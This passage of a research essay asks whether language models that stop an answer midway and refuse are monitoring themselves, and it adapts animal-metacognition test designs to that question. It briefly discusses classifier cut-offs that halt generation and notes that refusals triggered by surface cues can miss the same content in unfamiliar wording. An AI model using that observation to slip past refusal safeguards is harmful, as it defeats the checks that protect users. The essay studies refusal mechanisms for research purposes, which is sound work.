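# Testing whether mid-generation refusals reflect genuine self-monitoring in language models

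## What a mid-generation refusal is and what could cause it

In a mid-generation refusal, a language model writes a sentence or a paragraph of the requested answer, then stops and declines to continue. The cause could be self-monitoring, similar to a person catching themselves in the middle of a remark. The same text could also come from a model whose refusal was settled before its first word, or from one that has only learned to apologise after certain phrases.

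This problem also arises in research on animal behaviour. A monkey that skips a difficult trial may be responding to its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which pictures tend to go unrewarded. Psychologists have spent decades developing tests to distinguish these explanations. The tests carry over to language models, with the advantage that researchers can read and change a model's internal states. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs the full set on mid-generation refusals, but there is evidence on parts of the question.

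### How a chat model writes and learns to refuse

Given a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the response tokens, the program draws each new token yₜ from the distribution P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The model's input therefore includes the response so far as well as the prompt.

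The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and raises the chance of picking an unlikely token.

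Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers between input and output. At every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of 3,584 numbers that later layers build on. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and mixes in the values of those that match best, a step called attention. Serving software stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. This store matters here because it holds intermediate results that never appeared as words. But it holds no private record of writing the text, because the same model computes the same hidden states from the same tokens, whoever wrote them.

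This procedure has no separate review step, so a model that stops itself does so in an ordinary prediction step, by producing the first word of a refusal instead of the next word of the answer.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, harmful or not, and developers add refusal afterwards. They train the model on requests paired with suitable refusals, and often on preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from human comparisons which responses people prefer, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

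Training examples often put the refusal first. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) requires every response to a harmful request to open with a refusal statement, and moves any later refusal to the front. Models also tend to refuse early and in stock phrases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". The same paper examined 8,512 refusals from seven open models and found 31 that opened as if complying and declined afterwards. In 29 of those, the model declined before supplying anything the user had asked for, so only two meet the definition of a mid-generation refusal. Such refusals may well be more common in ordinary use, since the researchers capped responses at 128 tokens and switched off the models' reasoning modes.

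Some researchers now deliberately train models to stop late. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to recover from unsafe reasoning partway through and refuse. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses a related method and reports that 68.9% of first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the reasoning that the model generated, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. Both papers deal with the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than with stopping during the answer. Still, a late stop need not be spontaneous, because models can learn to stop late.

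### Five explanations for one stop

In an invented example with a harmless rule, a library offers a chat model that its developers have trained never to reveal how a mystery novel ends. A visitor asks what happens in *The Winter Ferry*, a novel that does not exist. The model writes that a passenger lies dead in a locked cabin, that suspicion falls on the captain, and that "the stopped watch on the table proves that". It then stops mid-sentence and apologizes, saying it was about to give away the ending.

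The least interesting possibility is an *external cut-off*, in which a separate system, not the model, ended the response. Howard and colleagues mention one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in which a classifier scores the partial response at each token and can halt generation. In the library example, a similar program may have stopped the text and inserted a stock apology when the model itself would have gone on to name the murderer.

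In a *prompt-triggered refusal*, the model writes the apology itself, but the prompt had already determined that it would refuse. On this account, the two sentences of plot came before a refusal that the question "what happens in" had made all but certain. There is good evidence that prompts can determine refusals in this way. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On all seven models, the classifier scored a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time. This makes prompt-triggered refusal the obvious default explanation, but nearly all of those refusals began immediately, so the result doesn't show that a refusal forty words into an answer has the same origin.

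The cause may instead be a *surface-cue refusal*, in which particular words or formats in the output set off a learned refusal. For example, "proves that", soon after mentions of a corpse and a watch, may resemble the places where apologies appeared in the training examples. Such a model would also break off an account of a real trial with similar wording, even though there is no ending to spoil, and it would reveal the murderer's name in a casual aside.

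*Content reading* requires more understanding from the model, which has to recognize that the text so far is giving away the plot, however it is worded. If the visitor had pasted in a friend's summary and asked for the next line, the model would have refused at the same point. This is real and useful comprehension, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

The remaining possibility is *self-specific monitoring*, in which the model uses information about its own states or intentions that a reader of the same text lacks. The unfinished sentence about the watch could end by saying that the watch proves the captain was on deck all night, which spoils nothing, or that it proves the ship's doctor did it. Even a reader who knows the novel can't tell which ending is coming, but the model's hidden states may already favour one. If, over many sentences as open as this one, the model stops when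 its states favour naming the culprit and continues when they favour the alibi, then something other than the visible text is causing it to stop.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word into a response by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected a pattern for that word into the model's activations at an earlier point, the model described it as intended, which suggests that its answer depended on its earlier states as well as on the text. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and disowning a word when questioned afterwards is very different from stopping an answer unprompted. Still, the result makes self-specific monitoring a hypothesis worth testing.

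One model may well have several of these mechanisms, and more than one can contribute to a single refusal. For example, a suspicious prompt might make it easier for a phrase in the output to trigger the apology.

### Why noticing is hard to tell from reading

The difficulty comes from the right-hand side of that bar, because every word the model writes returns to it as input. When the library's model writes that it was about to give away the ending, the sentence may be true, but the model may have produced it by reading the summary, as an outsider would. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any language model could take over another's conversation history and act as if it had been the speaker all along. For this reason Lindsey excludes inferences that pass through the model's own sampled output. A model can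 soundly conclude from its odd earlier replies that someone has tampered with it, but anyone who read those replies could conclude the same.

In a 1990 psychology paper on how people keep track of their own memory, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished an object level, where thinking happens, from a meta level, which holds a model of that thinking. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and *control* is the flow back. A student monitors when she judges that she hasn't learned a word pair, and exercises control when she studies it again. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) keep these two terms but find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Researchers often use the word for little more than a model revising its output after feedback.

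A mid-generation refusal looks like control, since the output changes course. The monitoring behind it is in doubt, particularly whether the model is monitoring the text or itself. Refusing also takes little control, because the model only has to write a different token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested a much harder task, in which a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while raising a score that the researchers computed from its hidden states by a rule they did not disclose. Across four open models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. This suggests that models are poor at deliberately controlling their internal states, but it hardly counts against self-monitoring in refusals, which don't require that kind of control.

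### What would count as self-monitoring

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, neither of which involves consciousness. Their experiments turned up simpler explanations for two well-known positive results.

One condition, *privileged access*, is that the report must depend on information about the system that an outside observer cannot recover from its inputs and outputs. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger, which you can know without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether language models have anything comparable, and its own results leave the question open for models without special training.

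The other condition is *second-order representation*, an internal state that represents another internal state rather than the external thing that state is about. Privileged access doesn't guarantee it. Every computation in a language model runs on hidden states, so using them is little evidence of introspection. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review, for example, reads its own hidden states but isn't considered introspective. Singh and colleagues draw an analogy to programming languages, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. This rule could be right nearly every time without representing anything about activations as such.

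In the ferry novel example, a hidden state that encodes "the doctor did it" is about the novel, while one that encodes "the next clause will name the culprit" is about the model's own processing. A simple circuit could link the first state directly to an apology, so that a strong enough "doctor" signal at the wrong moment makes "I'm sorry" more probable. The refusal would then depend on information that no reader has, without involving any second-order representation. Self-specific monitoring therefore has a weaker form, which requires only privileged access, and a stronger form, which also requires second-order representation.

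Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would support the stronger form, but they offer no decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. First, the state should generalise as its supposed content requires, so a signal for "about to break the rule" should appear across different ways of breaking it. Second, later processing should use the state as information about the model, for instance to hedge as well as to stop. Third, experimenters should be able to separate the content from the cue that usually accompanies it.

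Comșa and Shanahan draw the boundary of introspection elsewhere. Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. The model wrote a flat statement of fact at a low temperature and answered "low", and wrote something wild at a high temperature and answered "high". The temperature shaped the sentence's style, and the model inferred its answer from that style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection, even though the model relied on text that anyone could read.

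Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of someone whose temperature is taken while they sleep. The person wakes, sees the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but nobody would call this introspection. On their stricter definition, an AI introspects when it gains information about its internal states more reliably than an uninitiated third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They reran the temperature task on four models from OpenAI and Google, varying the style of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

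Accuracy in that comparison was no better than chance, so the reports also fail the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the example than against the definition. Song and colleagues also make a stronger, practical argument that if a third party can get the same information by the same method, the model's self-report provides nothing that an external evaluator couldn't.

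None of these researchers was writing about refusals, so the table extends their definitions to the library case. It treats the model's stated reason, that it was about to give away the ending, as the self-report.

| Explanation | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| External cut-off | No | No | No |
| Prompt-triggered refusal | No | No | No |
| Surface-cue refusal | Only where the cue happens to fit the state | No | No |
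| Content reading | Yes | No | No |
| Self-specific monitoring | Yes | Yes, if no outsider does as well as cheaply | Only with second-order representation |

The two definitions differ mainly on content reading. The model's internal leaning produces words, the model reads them, and that reading causes the stop, which is the same structure as in the elephant example. The lightweight definition includes this case, but the stricter one excludes it because a second model reading the same text would learn just as much.

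The strict definition has its own difficulty in the bottom row. Howard and colleagues predicted refusals with a classifier that has fewer than 5,200 parameters even on the largest model they tested. If an equally small classifier could tell from the hidden states that a sentence was going to name the culprit, an outsider using it might match the model with very little computation. Read literally, the definition would then exclude the model's own stop. That depends on whether such an outsider has "special knowledge of the situation", which the definition rules out. Aoki and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the observer see only the input and output texts, which seems the better standard for refusals.

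When a test compares how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it, the result also depends on how similar the two models are. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's answers to questions about language did track its own probabilities, but they tracked those of near-twins, such as copies trained from a different random start, about equally well. So if a model predicts itself better than a very different model does, the gap may only reflect the difference between the two models.

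### What turns on the answer

Developers and users need to know whether a model will still stop when the cues it was trained on are missing. If an external cut-off causes the stop, the same model would finish the sentence on a service that doesn't run one. If the prompt triggers the refusal, the model stops only when it recognises a bad request, and not when an innocent question leads to an answer that becomes unacceptable partway through. If the cause is a surface cue, the model will complete a summary that reveals the culprit in unfamiliar words, and tests that used familiar words will not have exposed the problem.

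Content reading should hold up much better under new wording, to the extent that the model understands it. A separate model reading the output could do the same job, though, so a developer who relies on content reading gains more convenience than security. Self-specific monitoring could in principle stop an answer while the text still looks harmless to every reader.

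## How animal researchers separate self-monitoring from learned cues

An animal can't explain why it skipped a trial, so psychologists have to design experiments that show whether it was responding to a learned cue or monitoring its own mental state. Critics found a simpler explanation for nearly every early result, and researchers designed later experiments to rule those explanations out.

### The opt-out test

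In the first such experiment, published in 1995 as *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, J. David Smith and colleagues had a single dolphin press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. The closer a low tone came to 2,100 hertz, the more often the dolphin got it wrong. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with a very easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after the lowest tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz. Rhesus monkeys later behaved similarly when judging how densely dots filled a patch of screen.

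The psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), lists four requirements for any opt-out test. The animal needs a main task that experimenters can score, and its performance on that task has to vary. It also needs a second response, such as declining the task, and the experimenters must check that this response correlates with success or failure on the main task. Several species meet all four requirements, but Hampton argues that meeting them doesn't reveal how the animal does it.

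Hampton separates private mechanisms, which depend on privileged access, from public ones. You use a private mechanism when you search your memory for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. If you instead judge from your training that you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the mechanism is public, because a friend could make that judgment about as well.

An animal could decline hard trials because of self-monitoring, learned cues or a plain dislike of certain stimuli. Experimenters therefore mix in forced trials, which the animal cannot decline, and compare them with the trials it chose to take. For example, a hypothetical monkey has to pick a remembered picture out of four. In every 100 trials, it remembers the picture on 60 and chooses correctly on 90% of those. On the other 40 it has forgotten the picture and guesses, so it is right 25% of the time. If every trial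 is forced, the monkey scores 54 + 10 = 64%. If it can decline trials, and declines 32 of the forgotten ones and 6 of the remembered ones, it takes 62 trials and gets about 51 right, which is 82%. A monkey that declined 38 trials at random would still score 64%.

The comparison between chosen and forced trials has to hold visible difficulty constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal is 80% accurate after short delays and 50% accurate after long ones, and that it has learned to decline whenever the delay is long. It will be more accurate overall on chosen trials than on forced ones, even though it is responding only to the length of the delay. At any single delay, however, its accuracy will be the same on both. A difference that remains among trials with the same delay and the same kind of stimulus must come from something that varies between trials that look alike.

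### A choice made before the test

In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Hampton moved the decision to decline ahead of the test. Crystal (2019), a psychologist who has studied the question in rats, writes that researchers came to treat this experiment as the gold standard for work on nonhuman animals.

Two monkeys learned a delayed matching task, in which they saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to touch the same picture among several. Hampton lengthened the delay until each monkey scored above chance but below perfect, so that it would sometimes forget. On some trials, after the delay but before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could accept or decline the test. Accepting earned a favourite food if the monkey then answered correctly, while declining always earned a less attractive food. On other trials, the monkey could only take the test.

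The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on those they had to take. They had no cue on the screen to guide their choice, since the test pictures had not yet appeared and Hampton changed the set of pictures every day. Their decision to accept a test depended on whether they remembered the picture.

Hampton then manipulated memory directly by omitting the first picture on occasional probe trials. With nothing to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test, although they had no history of reward or failure on such trials to learn from. But they could also have declined because the missing picture made the trial look unusual. This objection does not apply to the comparison of chosen with forced trials, which look alike up to the moment of choice.

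In a further test Hampton varied the delay, and both monkeys declined more often after long delays. One of them was no more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. *Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) concludes that this monkey was responding only to how long it had waited. It had passed the earlier test, so it seems to have switched to an outside cue when one was available. A positive result therefore shows only what an animal used under the conditions tested.

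Hampton also mentions a narrower alternative explanation. A monkey may be attentive on some trials and drowsy on others, and may have learned to accept the test when it feels alert or sits in a certain posture. To explain the trials with no picture, this account must also assume that seeing the picture makes the monkey alert, which is possible but ad hoc.

### How an animal could pass without monitoring itself

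The most detailed sceptical reply is a mathematical model by Jozefowiez and colleagues, who simulated an animal with only two properties. It perceives stimuli with some noise, and it makes whichever response has earned the most reward for stimuli that seemed similar. They applied the model to a 2007 experiment by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal, in which rats judged whether a signal was short (under four seconds) or long (over four). A correct answer earned a full reward and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials the rat could take a third option, which guaranteed half the reward.

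Call the full reward A, and let x be how long the signal seemed to the rat on this trial. From x and its past experience, the rat has some probability p of being right if it gives the likelier of the two answers. Animals often value a reward less than in proportion to its size, which the model expresses by raising the amount to a power c, with c below 1. Answering is then worth p × Aᶜ on average, and declining is worth (A/2)ᶜ. Declining is the better option when

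p × Aᶜ < (A/2)ᶜ, which simplifies to p < 1/2ᶜ.

With c = 1, the simulated rat never declines, because it would do so only if p fell below one half, which can't happen with two possible answers. The value of c that best fitted the real rats was 0.46, which puts the threshold at about 0.73. When a signal seems close to four seconds, p falls below this threshold and the simulated rat declines.

The model also does better on chosen trials than on forced ones, because the same 3.7-second signal seems a little different each time. The rat declines when the signal seems like four seconds, which is when it would probably answer wrongly. When the signal seems clearly short, the rat answers and is usually right. The model therefore meets both standard criteria, frequent declining on hard trials and higher accuracy on chosen ones, although nothing in it represents uncertainty.

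The model predicts higher accuracy on chosen trials at every signal length, but the rats showed this advantage only at the hardest lengths. It fit memory tasks less well. Jozefowiez and colleagues treated forgetting as growing noise in the remembered stimulus, and in their first version the simulated animal declined more tests as the delay grew, then fewer, unlike Hampton's monkeys. They fixed this by letting the simulated animal use elapsed time as a second cue. Hampton's monkeys had only about 100 trials with the new delays, which may have been too few to learn a rule for each. But both monkeys had trained extensively on two delays and could have extrapolated from those, and one evidently did come to rely on time.

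Smith and three colleagues published a similar model in 2008. In it, each trained response is strongest at its own stimulus and weakens with distance from it, while the tendency to decline is constant. Near the middle of the range, both trained responses are weaker than the tendency to decline, so the animal declines. Declining becomes the learned response to middling stimuli, just as pressing the left paddle is the learned response to high tones.

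The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a related argument in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008). He grants that animals have beliefs and desires of varying strength, but argues that when two courses of action have nearly equal pull, an animal hesitates and looks for an alternative without forming any belief about its own beliefs. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) summarises his later work with co-authors, in which he adds that the animal may simply judge an option risky, or feel anxious and do what relieves the anxiety. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the general difficulty as telling apart being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

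The sceptics' models are strong arguments against the richer reading of opt-out results, but much weaker ones against the claim that animals respond to something internal. On a given trial, the value x exists only inside the rat, and an observer who knows the exact length of the signal can't tell how long it seemed to the rat. The simulated rat has privileged access without second-order representation, because x is about the signal and not about the rat. The same is true of Carruthers's anxious monkey. An animal that relies on elapsed time doesn't need privileged access, since an observer could measure that time too.

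### Removing the cues one at a time

Hampton sorts the rival explanations for why an animal declines to answer by the source of the cue. *Environmental cues* are features of the trial that anyone can observe, such as the pitch of a tone, the similarity of two pictures or the length of a delay. *Behavioural cues* come from the animal's own conduct. Animals often waver when they don't know an answer, and they could learn to decline whenever they notice themselves wavering. *Response competition* involves no cue. A strong urge to answer suppresses the decline response, and the animal declines when it has no such urge. In *introspection*, the animal responds to a private signal such as the weakness of a memory. Hampton thinks researchers can conclude that an animal is introspecting only by excluding the other three explanations.

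The dolphin experiment ruled out none of these explanations, because pitch and difficulty went together, the dolphin visibly wavered near the threshold, and all three paddles were available at the same time. To test for an environmental cue, Hampton suggests moving the whole task to new pitches, for example 3,100 hertz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099. A dolphin that had learned to avoid tones near 2,100 hertz would have to learn again, but one that responded to its own uncertainty should decline the hard new tones immediately. Slow improvement would only show that the animal can learn a second set of cues.

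Researchers can also separate self-monitoring from outside cues by using trials whose difficulty isn't visible. In 1998 Smith and colleagues showed monkeys a list of four random shapes and then asked whether a single shape had been on it. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items on a list best, and these monkeys declined to answer more often when the shape came from the middle. The shape's appearance couldn't have prompted them to decline, because the experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to the four positions at random.

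Neither design controls for the animal's history of rewards, which an associative learner relies on. In a 2006 experiment with monkeys, Smith and colleagues therefore deferred the feedback. The monkey received all its rewards and penalty timeouts together after a set of several trials, so it couldn't tell which answer had earned which result. It still declined the trials that were hard for it. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), Mike Le Pelley showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model could reproduce the main findings from later work of this kind. Deferral weakens the connection between a response and its result but doesn't remove it, because sets in which the animal declined the hard trials still contain fewer timeouts, and an associative learner can pick that up over many sets.

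Transfer to a different kind of task is harder to explain by learned cues. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, describes the memory version of the task. The monkey saw six pictures, tried to find the one that reappeared among nine, and then chose a symbol. The high-confidence symbol earned a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after a wrong one, while the low-confidence symbol always earned a small reward. Before learning whether they were right, the monkeys chose the high-confidence symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

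Kornell, Son and Terrace trained monkeys to bet on their perceptual judgments, and the monkeys carried the skill over to memory. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept that their model may have difficulty with this result. The model can account for an animal declining trials in a new task that varies along the same dimension, such as a new range of densities, or along another dimension that the animal treats as similar, but a remembered photograph has little in common with the length of a line. In another experiment, Kornell, Son and Terrace let monkeys ask for hints while they learned to touch pictures in a fixed order, and the monkeys asked less as they learned the order. Here the monkeys used the same supposed signal to seek information they lacked rather than to avoid the trial.

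Even so, the monkeys could have used the same behavioural cue in both tasks. They took longer over answers that turned out wrong, and they also placed small bets after long pauses. Hampton points out that slowness goes with difficulty in both memory and perceptual tasks, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after a long pause would have passed the transfer test. Having the animal choose before the test, as in the 2001 experiment, largely solves this problem, because the animal hasn't yet had a question to hesitate over.

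Placing the choice before or after the test also prevents response competition. When a task requires the two responses to overlap, researchers can check for competition by increasing the reward. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, and the animal can bend down to look inside before choosing. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys look more when they haven't seen where the experimenter put the food. If a strong urge to grab suppresses looking, better food should strengthen the urge and reduce looking further. Subias and colleagues report that better food did not reduce looking in apes and macaques, and that in one study apes looked more for a better reward, even when they already knew where it was. They caution that apes may simply enjoy the sight of good food.

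An animal might also search by routine until it sees food. *Peek a boo!*, a study of capuchin monkeys, notes that earlier tasks offered only one way to search, which makes a fixed routine hard to exclude. The apes' results are evidence against a pure routine, because the apes looked less when they could hear the food rattling in a tube. When looking took more effort, they skipped only the unnecessary looks.

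Benjamin Basile and colleagues put these alternatives into one series of experiments in *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys* (2015). On a computer version of the information-seeking task, a monkey could take a memory test immediately or ask to see the answer again first. Six of the hypotheses did without memory monitoring:

- the monkey responds to its own behaviour, such as hesitation;
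- it has learned a rote sequence of responses;
- it reacts to surprise when an expected event fails to occur;
- answering and looking compete;
- it follows a general routine of searching until it finds something;
- it keeps its body turned towards the answer, so that posture does the remembering.

The experiments produced no support for any of the six alternative explanations. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it had faded by itself or the experimenters had weakened it. The study is strong because each alternative made its own prediction on a task that the same research group controlled throughout. Earlier work had usually excluded one explanation while leaving another open, as this table shows. It condenses Hampton's ratings of whether each kind of explanation could account for the result.

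| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones (1995) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Monkeys, position in a list (1998) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Monkeys, delayed matching with choice first (2001) | No | Unlikely | No |
| Apes and monkeys, opaque tubes (2001 and 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Rats, signal length with choice first (2007) | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
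| Monkeys, bets after answering (2007) | No | Possibly | No |

### When the response doesn't carry over

Pigeons are the clearest case of an animal failing to show self-monitoring. In delayed matching, they are no more accurate on the trials they choose to take than on forced ones, although they decline more often as the delay grows, as they might if they were aware of forgetting. The usual explanation, as Jozefowiez and colleagues report, is that the pigeons use the delay itself as a cue because long delays have gone with poor rewards. The researchers prefer this explanation to saying that pigeons "lack metacognition", since an animal that merely lacked it should decline at a steady low rate, whatever the delay.

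Individual monkeys fail too. In the 1998 list experiment, both monkeys declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. Abel found those trials difficult, so declining made sense, but Baker declined them despite being highly accurate on them. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer on those trials, because a monkey that used its own slowness as the cue would decline slow trials even when it could answer them accurately.

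Results with capuchin monkeys remain mixed after many attempts. In *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* (2025), Beran and Friedlein had monkeys bet on an upcoming memory test, either right after seeing the picture or after a delay. Most bet the same way across trial types. This null result is hard to interpret because the monkeys may have had no signal to go on, or they may have had one and never learned to use it when betting. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they opt out strategically.

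Training on that scale also complicates the positive results, because it gives an animal many chances to learn cues that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Brown (2015) calls the evidence for a private cue provisional, even in a thesis titled *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*.

Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same data. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, held that low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the results of every existing method, though they had reported metacognition in rats two years earlier. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, answered that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Opinion on apes and macaques has since moved towards Smith's side. According to Subias and colleagues, most researchers now agree that these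 animals can monitor some of their cognitive processes, and that low-level associative learning can't fully explain their behaviour. The evidence from transfer and from choices made before the test supports this view, but it doesn't settle whether the monkeys represent their own states. Like people, monkeys can also become overconfident because of misleading cues other than the memory itself, such as how similar the pictures look.

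### Evidence from the brain

Researchers can only infer an internal signal from behaviour, so some have looked for it directly. Adam Kepecs and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence* (2008), had rats sniff a mixture of two odours and report which was stronger. They recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that deals with expected rewards. After the rat had chosen but before it learned the outcome, the firing of many neurons depended on how likely the choice was to be right. Their firing differed between correct and wrong choices even when the mixture was identical, so the neurons can't have been responding to the mixture alone.

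Kepecs and colleagues could account for the signal with a simple calculation of the distance between what the rat perceived and the boundary between the two categories. Nearly the same quantity leads an animal to decline in the sceptics' model. The recording therefore confirms that the private variable exists but leaves open whether the rat represents it as a fact about itself.

Researchers also have to disturb the signal to test whether the animal uses it, because a recording can't show that. Armin Lak and colleagues did so in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (2014). Their rats chose between odours and then waited for a reward that came after an unpredictable delay if they were right and never came if they were wrong. Rats normally wait longer when they are more likely to be right, as they should. When the researchers temporarily silenced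 the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug, waiting times no longer followed confidence as they had before, but the odour choices stayed just as accurate.

Waiting time also helps address the worry that an animal judges its chances of being right only by how long it hesitated. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, another study of rats, found that waiting time reflected confidence much more faithfully than reaction time did. If the rats had relied only on their reaction time, their waiting time could not have contained more information about their accuracy than reaction time did, so they must have had another source of information.

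Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues applied the same logic to macaques in *Causal Neural Network of Metamemory for Retrospection in Primates* (2017). The monkeys said whether they had seen a picture before and then bet on the answer. Brain scans linked good betting to one area of the prefrontal cortex for older memories and to another for recent ones. Silencing either area impaired bets only about the corresponding kind of memory, and the monkeys still recognised the pictures as well as before.

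This double pattern is more informative than a single impairment, because a drug that merely made the monkeys sleepy or less interested in food should have impaired all their bets. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) also found that monkeys' introspection about memory depends on the upper prefrontal cortex, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex. This differs from the finding in rats, which suggests that the brain region involved depends on the species or the kind of judgment.

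The inactivation studies show that judging an answer requires some processing that giving the answer does not. A simple account in which one process both produces the answer and sets the bet can't explain that. Defenders of the associative models can still argue that the silenced areas compute the value of waiting or betting from the noisy percept. Silencing them would then disrupt the bet but not the answer, even if the animal had no second-order representation. To exclude this, experimenters would need to show that animals use the same signal for several different purposes, and that they still value rewards normally without it.

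Statistical measures of confidence have the same limit. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* tested four macaques for 20 days and measured how much of the information behind their answers was also reflected in their confidence. Every monkey scored above zero in both a perceptual and a memory task. This score corrects for a general tendency to be confident, but the simulated rat would also score above zero.

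### Rules for designing a test

An opt-out test needs to give subjects a reason to decline. Jozefowiez and colleagues imagine a person who wins 100 dollars for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. Even with perfect self-knowledge, that person should always answer. Subjects that never opt out may therefore be responding sensibly to the payoffs, and an experimenter should vary the payoffs before concluding that the subjects can't tell when they are wrong.

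The experimenter, not the subject, has to decide which trials are forced, and should do so at random. If forced trials are harder or come later in the session, a difference in accuracy is not evidence about the subject's choice. The experimenter should then compare forced and chosen trials within groups that match on everything an observer could see.

If possible, the subject should choose whether to decline before it starts responding. Otherwise, the experimenter should record hesitation and other by-products of difficulty and check whether they are as good as actual accuracy at predicting when the subject declines.

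New material should differ from the training material in the suspected cue but keep the same underlying difficulty. Only the first responses count, because feedback can teach the animal a new rule after that. Hampton and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys relatively few critical trials in their tubes study for this reason. They also arranged the earlier training so that rewards couldn't teach the monkeys to look only when the food was hidden from them.

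Another useful approach is to change the animal's internal state directly, for example by silencing a brain area, while keeping the visible situation the same. This works only if the experimenter measures the main task at the same time and includes a comparison that silencing should not affect. Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same species with several designs because each has a different weakness, but they warn that animals may use a different strategy in each.

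Researchers could go on ruling out cue-based explanations indefinitely, because someone can always propose another cue. Jozefowiez and colleagues liken inferring metacognition from the failure of current models to arguing for intelligent design. They want a working model of self-monitoring that predicts the data better than its competitors. In practice, researchers would write down before the experiment what an animal using learned cues and an animal monitoring itself would each do, then run the trials on which the two predictions differ.

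## Collecting refusals and excluding those settled elsewhere

A dolphin declines a trial by pressing a paddle used only for that purpose, so the experimenter can't misread the response. A language model's refusals are ordinary text, and a response that breaks off partway may have stopped because of a separate program, the prompt, or training that rewards late stops. Researchers need to rule out these causes before they test for self-monitoring.

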